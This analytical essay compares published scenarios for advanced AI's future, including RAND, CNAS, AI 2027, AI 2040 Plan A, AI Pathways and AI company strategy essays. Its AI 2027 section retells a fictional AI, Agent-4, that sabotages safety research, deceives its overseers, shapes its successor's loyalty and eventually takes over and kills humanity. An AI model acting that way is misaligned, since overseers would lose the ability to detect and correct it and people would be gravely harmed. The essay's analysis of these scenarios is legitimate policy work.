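Citizens could also lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals, and measures of national power would not show it. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes how this might happen without a dramatic moment. Decisions would seem to get easier until AI had shaped every option people had. This could happen in Cold War 2, and equally in a world where the citizens' own country had won.

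The AGI Coup looks much the same from all four standpoints, because governments and citizens all lose control to machines. Yet RAND puts it in the same column as The Wild Frontier, where companies, political radicals and perhaps individuals gain power that states used to hold, a change some of them would welcome. RAND defines the column by what happens to the United States and its adversaries, so it includes both the defeat of humanity and a transfer of power among people.

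### What the grid ties to victory

Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose extreme outcomes, including improbable ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. They do not claim to cover every future. They also warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may overemphasize technical matters and reflect the experts' blind spots.

The interviewees did not overlook the distribution of gains within countries. Virtually all of them worried that society would not be resilient enough to cope even with AGI that did as people intended. Pavel and colleagues discuss jobs and social unrest in several scenarios, but these effects mostly depend on which country gains. The United States manages the disruption or soon overcomes it when it gains, while Americans suffer high unemployment and unrest when China gains in Authoritarian Advantage.

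None of the eight scenarios has the United States gain power while many Americans become poorer. That combination is easy to imagine, since AGI could increase company profits and military strength while reducing the demand for labour. A government that planned only with RAND's grid might assume that gaining power abroad would solve its problems at home.

RAND has since studied domestic disruption separately. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from AI. The games cover a period when economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse, and participants identified what governments would need to prepare beforehand.

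RAND's scenarios also lack an axis for the speed of diffusion, although several outcomes depend on it. In the democratic coalition scenario, American firms, universities and government agencies quickly put AGI to use, and the profits pay for further development. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion is slow, the United States could develop AGI first and gain little from it for years. Pavel and colleagues raise a related doubt, that a country following closely behind the leader might get the same benefits.

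China's priorities make this a practical concern. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) likewise cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. A fuller grid would include a world where American companies build the best systems but Chinese factories and ministries make more use of China's own.

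### Having AGI and gaining from it

A later work separates possession from advantage. Jacob Stokes wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes makes no forecast of when AGI will arrive, and instead examines the choices that the United States and China would face in four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is about to achieve it.
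3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Since either country could be ahead in the second and third phases, there are six situations in all. The phases specify who has AGI but not who benefits. The fourth also allows for the outcome that has no column in RAND's table. Officials may not know which phase they are in, since AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing.

Stokes then considers five ways in which AGI could change a country's power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and political effects that follow from the others. A country could gain in one way and lose in another. Developing AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would also have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to.

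This is a better basis for planning than a column that already names the winner, because an official can ask which step might fail. It also casts doubt on whether both countries are in the same race. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

The recommendations return to an American standpoint. They include preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, and running an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing it. A Chinese strategist could accept the whole framework and recommend the same measures against the United States.

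CNAS also recommends talks with China, and expects rivalry to keep conflicting with the need for coordination. The Cold War 2 scenario leaves little room for coordination, but in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It is too early to know whether these talks will reduce any risk. RAND's grid has no scenario in which the two powers are equally strong and cooperate effectively on safety.

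### What rivals might both want

Disputes about AGI strategy often begin by sorting futures into good and bad, which RAND's interviewees resisted doing. A CNAS commentary (2025) observed that people often describe the policy debate as one between "optimists and doomers", and called this too simple. Proposals in that debate range from a huge state project for building AGI to military action to stop anyone from building it. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* identifies more specific disputes over timelines, capabilities, risks and definitions.

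In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to turn the polarised debate towards practical strategies. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful agency, and a global security system that keeps rivals stable enough for anyone to build that way of life.

Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduces Fudan University's Chinese translation of the paper. Yuan writes that the quarrel between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat hides the question of what humanity must keep under its own control. Both camps have reason to care about that question, because those who want faster progress need enough peace to enjoy its benefits, and those who fear extinction need someone to still be able to stop a dangerous system.

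Yuan was most struck by the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ...". The AGI Coup is such a future for both countries, and The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage could each become one for the losing side. The two governments therefore have a reason to work together to prevent some outcomes, even while each hopes to lead.

However, citizens may not benefit when their governments pursue this shared interest. In Authoritarian Advantage, the Chinese government keeps its capacity for self-determination and uses AGI to identify and repress dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. An agreement that protected both governments from losing control could still allow that use of AGI.

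## AI 2027, AI 2040 and AI Pathways

RAND arranged its eight futures in a grid that shows how they differ. AI 2027, AI 2040: Plan A and AI Pathways instead tell detailed stories, and readers have to work out for themselves which conditions vary. The AI Futures Project, which debated the speed of AI's spread with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote the first two. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, published AI Pathways.

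| Work | What stays the same | What varies | Outcomes |
| - | - | - | - |
| AI 2027 | Very fast progress, rivalry between the US and China, and very few actors in control | Whether the most capable AI does as its developers intend | Human extinction in one ending, prosperity in the other |
| AI 2040: Plan A | How fast AI would advance if nobody held it back | Compared with AI 2027: the pace that governments allow, the secrecy of research and the number of leading companies | One recommended future |
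| AI Pathways | A desirable outcome | What kind of AI people build, and who builds it | Two hopeful futures |

### One story up to a vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict as accurately as possible how superhuman AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues drew on trend data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors.

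OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a system called Agent-1 makes its work on algorithms 50% faster. China has too few advanced chips, and its government starts to merge the country's best researchers into a single project led by a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's next system, Agent-2. A month later, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. But its algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because other parts of the research limit the pace.

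Agent-4 is the first system to deliberately work against OpenBrain. Its training rewarded succeeding at tasks and impressing its overseers, and it ends up putting knowledge, resources and power ahead of following OpenBrain's rules. It secretly does poor work on safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

In AI 2027, when OpenBrain's testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though they had been sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, but such probes often give false alarms, so the evidence remains circumstantial.

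In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two versions, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to carry on and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

### The race ending and the slowdown ending

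If the committee carries on, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and it uses the rivalry with China to win a place in the armed forces. By the end of 2028, factories under its direction make a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves only themselves. In mid-2030, the AI that enforces the treaty finds that people are an obstacle to its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

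If the committee slows down, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question older versions of Agent-4 separately about the same research, and the versions contradict one another, which exposes the lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, makes research 20 times faster instead of 70, but it reasons in English that people can read. By trying different training methods and reading the resulting thoughts, the researchers produce Safer-2, which has the intended goals. Two generations later, they have a superintelligence that seems to share those goals.

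OpenBrain loses its lead over China by slowing down. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government direct industry. He shuts down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The American superintelligence can then make a favourable deal with its weaker Chinese rival, which has betrayed its own government. Cures for many diseases and a basic income follow. Around 2030, a bloodless coup aided by AI brings elections to China, and countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

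### What the vote leaves unchanged

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending to show "a more hopeful way things could end" from roughly the same premises. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland recall that this ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is partly normative, because the team chose the kind of result it wanted and then looked for the most likely way to get there.

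Progress is extremely fast in both endings. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, only about five months after OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in the race ending. The rivalry with China also continues. In one ending, the American government turns down a Chinese request for a pause, and in the other, diplomats discuss a pause and a joint project but agree to neither.

Very few actors hold power in either ending of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls AI, while in the race ending a committee of ten gradually loses control to the AI. *AI 2027* draws this parallel in a footnote, using C. S. Lewis's word "conditioners" for those who can shape all later generations as they please. The conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. Measured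 by the number of companies, power is more concentrated in the hopeful slowdown ending, because that is where the government closes OpenBrain's rivals.

Daily life in the two endings is also similar for a while. In 2029, both worlds have cures for many diseases, a basic income and a peace treaty with China. The endings share a sentence, almost word for word, about AI in government managing the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. People in one ending have about a year left to live, but they could not tell this from their own prosperity. The endings differ in whether humans can control the AI, which few people in either world can check.

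That difference depends on both the vote and the researchers then finding a training method that works, which takes them about three months. AI 2027 calls its own assumptions about alignment optimistic. If the work took ten years, the same vote might only postpone the takeover, but neither ending covers that case.

### How the hopeful ending became a warning

In its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its power, and treats both outcomes as plausible. The members might give it up because some of them may prefer democracy and alert Congress if the others plot against it. They might instead keep it for good, since a superintelligence could show them a safe and non-violent way to do so.

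A year later, in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project described its prediction in AI 2027 more starkly, as a race to build smarter-than-human AI that would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, shortens this to "oligarchy or extinction". On this reading, the ending that most readers thought was good is also a disaster, though a lesser one than extinction.

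Only the judgement of the story had changed. AI 2027 had warned in 2025 that this ending was not a recommendation, although it presented the vote to slow down as the better choice.

The conditions that AI 2027 holds fixed could have been different. In a later variant, the AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, a situation it considered closer to the real market at the start of 2026.

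When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the story's speed. It also estimated when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The three forecasters' median dates for this ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming developers went as fast as the technology allowed. In the story, Agent-3 reaches roughly that level in March 2027. The dates don't make either ending more likely than the other, because both involve the same fast progress.

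### Plan A: more time and more companies

AI 2040: Plan A came out in July 2026. Four of its six authors had also written AI 2027, but this time they were recommending a course of action. In their launch post, also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as the "least bad plan" they know of. They assume that the American government makes good decisions, and then try to predict how everyone else would react. The story goes as follows:

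1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence. They trace nearly all AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. AI companies publish their research. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
3. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI that matches the best human experts.
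4. This AI works on the alignment problem in heavily guarded data centres. The pause can continue for as long as the problem remains unsolved.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI shares their aims, they give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Human governments go on making policy. Superintelligence follows.

*Introducing Plan A* explains why the plan doesn't simply stop AI for a century. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia eventually did. The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and inspectors couldn't enforce a deal once a few hidden computers were enough to train dangerous AI.

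If the deal collapses, the plan requires both sides to destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise, Kokotajlo explains in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the new race would be much faster than the old one, because computing power would have kept growing during the agreement, perhaps by ten or a hundred times.

The slowdown is meant to delay superintelligence, but economic growth still accelerates until the economy roughly doubles every year, far faster than any country has ever grown. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. A citizens' dividend replaces lost wages, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

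Plan A and the slowdown ending of AI 2027 are both hopeful stories about slowing down, but they call for very different policies.

| | Slowdown ending of AI 2027 | Plan A |
| - | - | - |
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | 2040 |
| Leading developers | One American and one Chinese | Dozens, in several countries |
| Research | Open to vetted insiders | Public, apart from the models themselves |
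| Policy towards China | Win the race | Agree limits and inspect each other |
| Who directs the best AI | A committee of 10 to 20 people | Many competing companies, under public rules |

Plan A disperses power among companies more than among countries. Many companies can build advanced AI, but the United States and China together control nearly all the chips. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who accept the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Brazil, for example, would get excellent AI but have little say over how anyone develops it.

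### Odds and objections

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining these estimates gives a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. The range is provisional because Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, as he discussed on a podcast for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

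Many objections concern politics. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suspects that much of the story is too "out there" to persuade politicians. Axios' *First look* lists a deadlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. In the same article, Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. This is a fair defence of recommending the plan, but it means that the plan may be useful mainly as a standard for more modest proposals.

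Tóth Csaba, a reader of the launch post, points to a missing possibility: the American government could take over the AI companies. Many voters dislike these companies, and the legal powers already exist. He also doubts that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it in private hands. This objection is strong because the team had already imagined something similar in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where the President uses those powers.

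Publishing all research also has a drawback. Companies would have less reason to pursue discoveries they could not keep to themselves, but any discovery that made AI cheaper to train would also reach secret projects, and inspections could stop working sooner as a result. And if AI is the normal technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the world would be policing chips to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway.

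Other readers accept that the plan could work but dislike the future it leads to. In its epilogue, people receive property rights in space, and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that differences in wealth from before AGI would then last forever, leaving a permanent underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards. It still describes this future as one to be grateful for and ranks it among the best 5% of realistic futures. A future can therefore be much better than expected and still include something people should reject.

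The interview describes life in the 2030s as "bewildering, materially abundant, and socially chaotic all at once". A world in which 92% of people have no job may be bleak for someone whose identity depends on their work, whatever their income. Kokotajlo expects some of the social changes to be bad.

### Two hopeful worlds in AI Pathways

According to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. But the Foresight Institute had already described two other hopeful futures in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts in AI, economics and other fields. They chose ideas that people often mention but rarely picture in detail, because most discussion of AI assumes AGI, short timelines or centralised control.

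In the Tool AI pathway, AI becomes very powerful, but developers limit its ability to act on its own. People use it as an assistant and get many of the benefits that others expected from AGI, without the risks of building AGI. Automation still threatens wages, so national and regional funds buy shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens.

The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, people speed up technological development from the bottom up and favour inventions that protect them. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money by serving the electricity grid and supply power when it fails. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The most successful projects sell services to existing systems rather than trying to replace them.

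AI Pathways presents both worlds as hopeful, but some people still lose out in each. Poverty remains a problem in the Tool AI pathway. In the d/acc pathway, rich communities can afford backup power for several days, while poor ones lose power when the grid fails.

The main doubt about Tool AI is whether it can last. Nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario preferred such a future, at least in the near term. But a reader reported that only one of 39 votes in a survey they had run on the Effective Altruism Forum was for banning AI agents. A member of the project team replied that the experts saw Tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for AGI.

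Even an interim version has since become harder. GO-Science found in June 2026 that AI already worked with high autonomy, and many companies now depend on agents to write software. In 2025, governments might have discouraged products that hardly anyone used, but now they would have to take useful ones away. A country that did so alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage.

The doubts about d/acc are more practical. The same reader argued that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity, that farms under artificial light waste energy, and that most scientists would rather specialise than juggle the several kinds of career the pathway imagines for them. Cheaper technology could resolve the first two objections. It is less certain that defences will keep up with attacks. In Decentralised mayhem, one of the paired endings from the Centre for Future Generations, powerful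 AI is also widely available, but small organisations have poor defences and criminals thrive. The d/acc pathway depends on communities building better defences in time, and on someone paying for them.

### Hopeful futures that need opposite policies

A government that wanted a good outcome could aim for the slowdown ending, Plan A, Tool AI or d/acc, but it could not prepare for all four at once. In the slowdown ending, merging the leading companies restores the American lead. The same merger would defeat Plan A, which needs many companies at the frontier, and would go against the central idea of d/acc.

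The hopeful futures split differently over autonomous AI. The Tool AI pathway is defined by a strict limit on it, but in Plan A and the slowdown ending, AI agents do most of the alignment research, so a government that banned them would lose most of its capacity for that research. The futures also conflict over whether to publish research. In Plan A, publishing lets companies catch up and outsiders check their work, but it would also make it easier to build the agents that a Tool AI policy is meant to prevent.

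Some of these conflicts are matters of timing. A country could limit agents for ten years and then use them for alignment research, which seems close to what the interviewed experts had in mind. Others are harder to avoid. Once a government has closed five AI companies and moved their computing power and staff to a sixth, it cannot easily recreate the competition it ended.

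## How AI companies describe the future

AI 2027, Plan A and AI Pathways all depend on what AI companies decide to do, but people outside those companies wrote them. The companies also describe the future themselves, mostly in strategy statements and in essays by their leaders. Two statements from 2023 come closest to scenario sets, one by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

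### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. They differ in how hard it is to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people, a factual question whose answer could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". This distinguishes them from the best, middle and worst cases that scenario planners advise against, although the two sets look similar.

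| Scenario | How hard is it to make advanced AI safe? | What Anthropic said it would do |
| - | - | - |
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with wider risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train AI |
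| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and urge the world not to build such systems |

The plan also covers cases between these. If safety was moderately easy, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. If it was harder, the best hope seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

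The names are misleading because they don't indicate how good each world would be. In the optimistic scenario, AI could still put many people out of work, help criminals or upset the balance of power between countries. The pessimistic scenario could turn out reasonably well if governments accepted the evidence and nobody built the dangerous systems. "Easy", "hard" and "impossible" would be more accurate. Difficulty is a mixed axis, like controllability, because hardly anyone would hope for "impossible".

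The document's strength is that it links each answer to an action. Anthropic planned two kinds of research, one to make AI safer and one to measure how safe it is. The second would be useful in every scenario, because it could show that systems were safe or convince others that nobody could make them safe.

Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed, so it said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient, which leaves that judgment to a company with products to sell. The scenarios also don't differ in who controls AI, although the document mentions reckless competition between companies or nations as a danger.

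### OpenAI's safest quadrant

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, describes the future along two axes: whether AGI arrives soon or in the distant future, and whether "takeoff", the improvement from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, is slow or fast. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes the key passage, which begins "Many of us think the safest quadrant" and identifies that quadrant as short timelines with a slow takeoff. The wording is cautious, since it reports what many people at OpenAI thought and ranks the quadrants only by safety.

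The argument depends on a compute overhang, AI researchers' term for computing power that exists but nobody is yet using for advanced AI. If AGI arrived after a long delay, chips would be much better and more plentiful, so developers could expand the first system almost at once. If it arrived soon, they would first have to build more chips and data centres. That slower takeoff would give researchers time to learn from each system and society time to adapt. The passage adds that short timelines seem easier to coordinate, but gives no reason.

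If this reasoning is right, an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, so the axes are not independent. OpenAI gave reasons for its preference but didn't describe life in any of the four quadrants, so they don't amount to a set of scenarios.

Readers of the LessWrong post raised several objections. One argued that if AGI came very soon, companies would not yet have bought all the computing power they could, so the overhang might already be large. Another thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and worsened the race between companies, which would make coordination harder. A third pointed out that Altman had since sought money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the available computing power. Another reader defended OpenAI, noting that it had delayed releasing GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race.

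OpenAI later moved towards the gradual end of the takeoff axis. According to The Decoder, it stopped expecting AGI to arrive as one dramatic breakthrough and began to describe a continuous series of small improvements. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* still calls the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

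### Essays by Amodei and Altman

Company leaders have written at greater length under their own names. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described AI's possible benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the second essay to 26 January 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025.

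| Essay | Who controls AI | Who gains | How fast AI spreads |
| - | - | - | - |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | A coalition of democracies, if its strategy works | Nearly everyone, if rich countries and companies make the effort | At different speeds in different fields, mostly within 5–10 years |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Varied: AI itself, criminals, governments or companies | Possibly a very small group, unless governments tax and the rich give | Fast, with slow adopters only delaying the effects |
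| *The Gentle Singularity* | No single person, company or country, if society follows the advice | Everyone, through cheap access and new policies | Fast, but smoothly enough for people to adapt |

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right", so he assumes a good outcome. He examines the speed of change most carefully. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, and then considers what would still limit it. Cells grow at a fixed rate, some data do not exist, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore rejects both the view that AI would transform the world instantly and the view that greater intelligence would add very little.

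He is less confident that the gains will reach everyone. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could spread to the poorest countries within 5–10 years. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person, also within 5–10 years. Starting from the essay's figure of about $2,000 a person, income growing at that rate would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so matching China's present income would take the full decade.

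Amodei sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy, so he treats democratic control as something people must fight for. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, deny them to rivals, and offer AI's benefits to countries that support it. This resembles RAND's scenario of a leading democratic coalition. Amodei accepts that not everyone would agree with the essay's political choices, but he doesn't work out what would happen to the medical and economic gains if the coalition failed.

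In his second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei examines such failures. He repeats the first essay's definition of powerful AI, so the hopeful essay and the alarming one describe the same technology. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and to advise a government about them. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, obey anyone, including terrorists, or serve a dictator or a rogue company. Even if they only traded peacefully, they could cause mass unemployment. Among the company documents, this essay comes closest to keeping capability fixed while varying who controls it.

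Amodei ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He worries that a few people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which equalled about 2% of American annual output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when the essay appeared. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions. Citizens might then lose political influence because the economy would no longer need their work. To share the gains, he recommends progressive taxation and more philanthropy.

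In the essay, Amodei also responds to the argument that AI will spread slowly. He agrees that some firms will take years to adopt AI, which is why he gave a range of one to five years when he predicted in 2025 that it could displace half of entry-level office jobs. But he expects start-ups to help slower firms adopt it or to take their place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, and employment data can eventually resolve the disagreement.

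Altman (2025) says developers should first solve alignment, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The order matters because power could become concentrated while developers are still solving alignment, as it does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Altman doesn't explain what would make a company or government in that position share its advantage.

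In the essay, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to "go really wrong". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) therefore goes too far in summarising its thesis as AI being "all upside". The essay's weaker point is its assumption that people will adapt in time. Altman supports this with the industrial revolution, after which people found new kinds of work. Amodei doubts that this precedent will hold, because AI improves faster than earlier machines did and could also do many of the new jobs.

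### From slowing down to handing over decisions

*The Adolescence of Technology* calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 plan to persuade the world, in a pessimistic scenario, to prevent dangerous AI, which would be of little use if nobody could prevent it. Amodei does leave room for much stronger action if clearer evidence of danger appears. He also suggests denying chips to authoritarian countries for a few years so that democracies can build AI more carefully.

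Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In a later essay, he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that rules requiring companies to disclose information were no longer enough. He wanted binding regulation and compulsory technical tests for the most advanced models, like those for aircraft. By mid-September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) had reported a split among technology companies over calls for a coordinated slowdown.

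In November, company leaders argued about how much authority people should give AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They start from safety, arguing that if AI proves better than any person at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it decide could cost lives. Self-driving cars are the usual example.

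Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk, by contrast, has long expected superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", though he supports technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thinks letting AI govern is a terrible idea, but has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also accused rival executives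 of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mills lists several, including a February interview in which Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI systems distributing resources to people. The essay presents this as one of several possible economies, all of which Amodei says have many potential problems. He also writes that governments should not turn their economic policy over to AI even if it could do the job, and that he doesn't want AI to replace judges. But he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" for poor countries. The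 essay therefore gives some support to both his critics and his denial.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some cases fall between the two. He once predicted that AI would lead research projects and give orders to the people working on them, a task that includes authority over people. Writing software is also a task, but at an AI company it can mean building the next AI. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Amodei accepts that this kind of autonomy may need limits.

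The November dispute concerns how many important decisions people let AI make. It can't be reduced to optimism against pessimism, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all lead efforts to build very powerful AI. Controllability and concentration of power don't cover it either, because people could let AI make most important decisions even if it did exactly what its operators intended and thousands of firms owned it. A scenario writer could add an axis that runs from AI that only advises to AI whose decisions take effect without human approval. Both ends can be described neutrally, and informed people disagree about which is better in medicine, transport and war.

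### Do these stories serve the companies?

Critics point out that the people who write the hopeful essays sell AI. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter post that favours technological growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and describes his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Amodei shares the concern in principle, and gave the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits before 2024.

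Frightening stories can also serve a company, by implying that its products are extraordinarily powerful and that it is more responsible than its rivals. Quartz describes *The Adolescence of Technology* as "a positioning statement" by someone who helps lead the gold rush he warns about. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's promises to a fine-sounding statement from an oil company that promises to act on climate change once the threat becomes real. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that *Core views on AI safety* never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders and staff, all of whom stand to gain from going faster.

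In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei spreads fear to protect Anthropic's market position, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he expects. Sincerity is hard to verify from an essay, so what the writers sacrifice is better evidence of it.

That evidence is mixed. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from the company's success. They still have an interest in its growth, because a more valuable company would give them more to donate and more influence. Anthropic has also supported regulation and chip export controls when these conflicted with American government policy. People warned Amodei that this could bring unfavourable treatment, but by his account, Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke out. Demand for AI grew quickly in the same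 period, so the rise doesn't show that speaking out helped the company financially, but it does make it hard to argue that speaking out did much financial harm.

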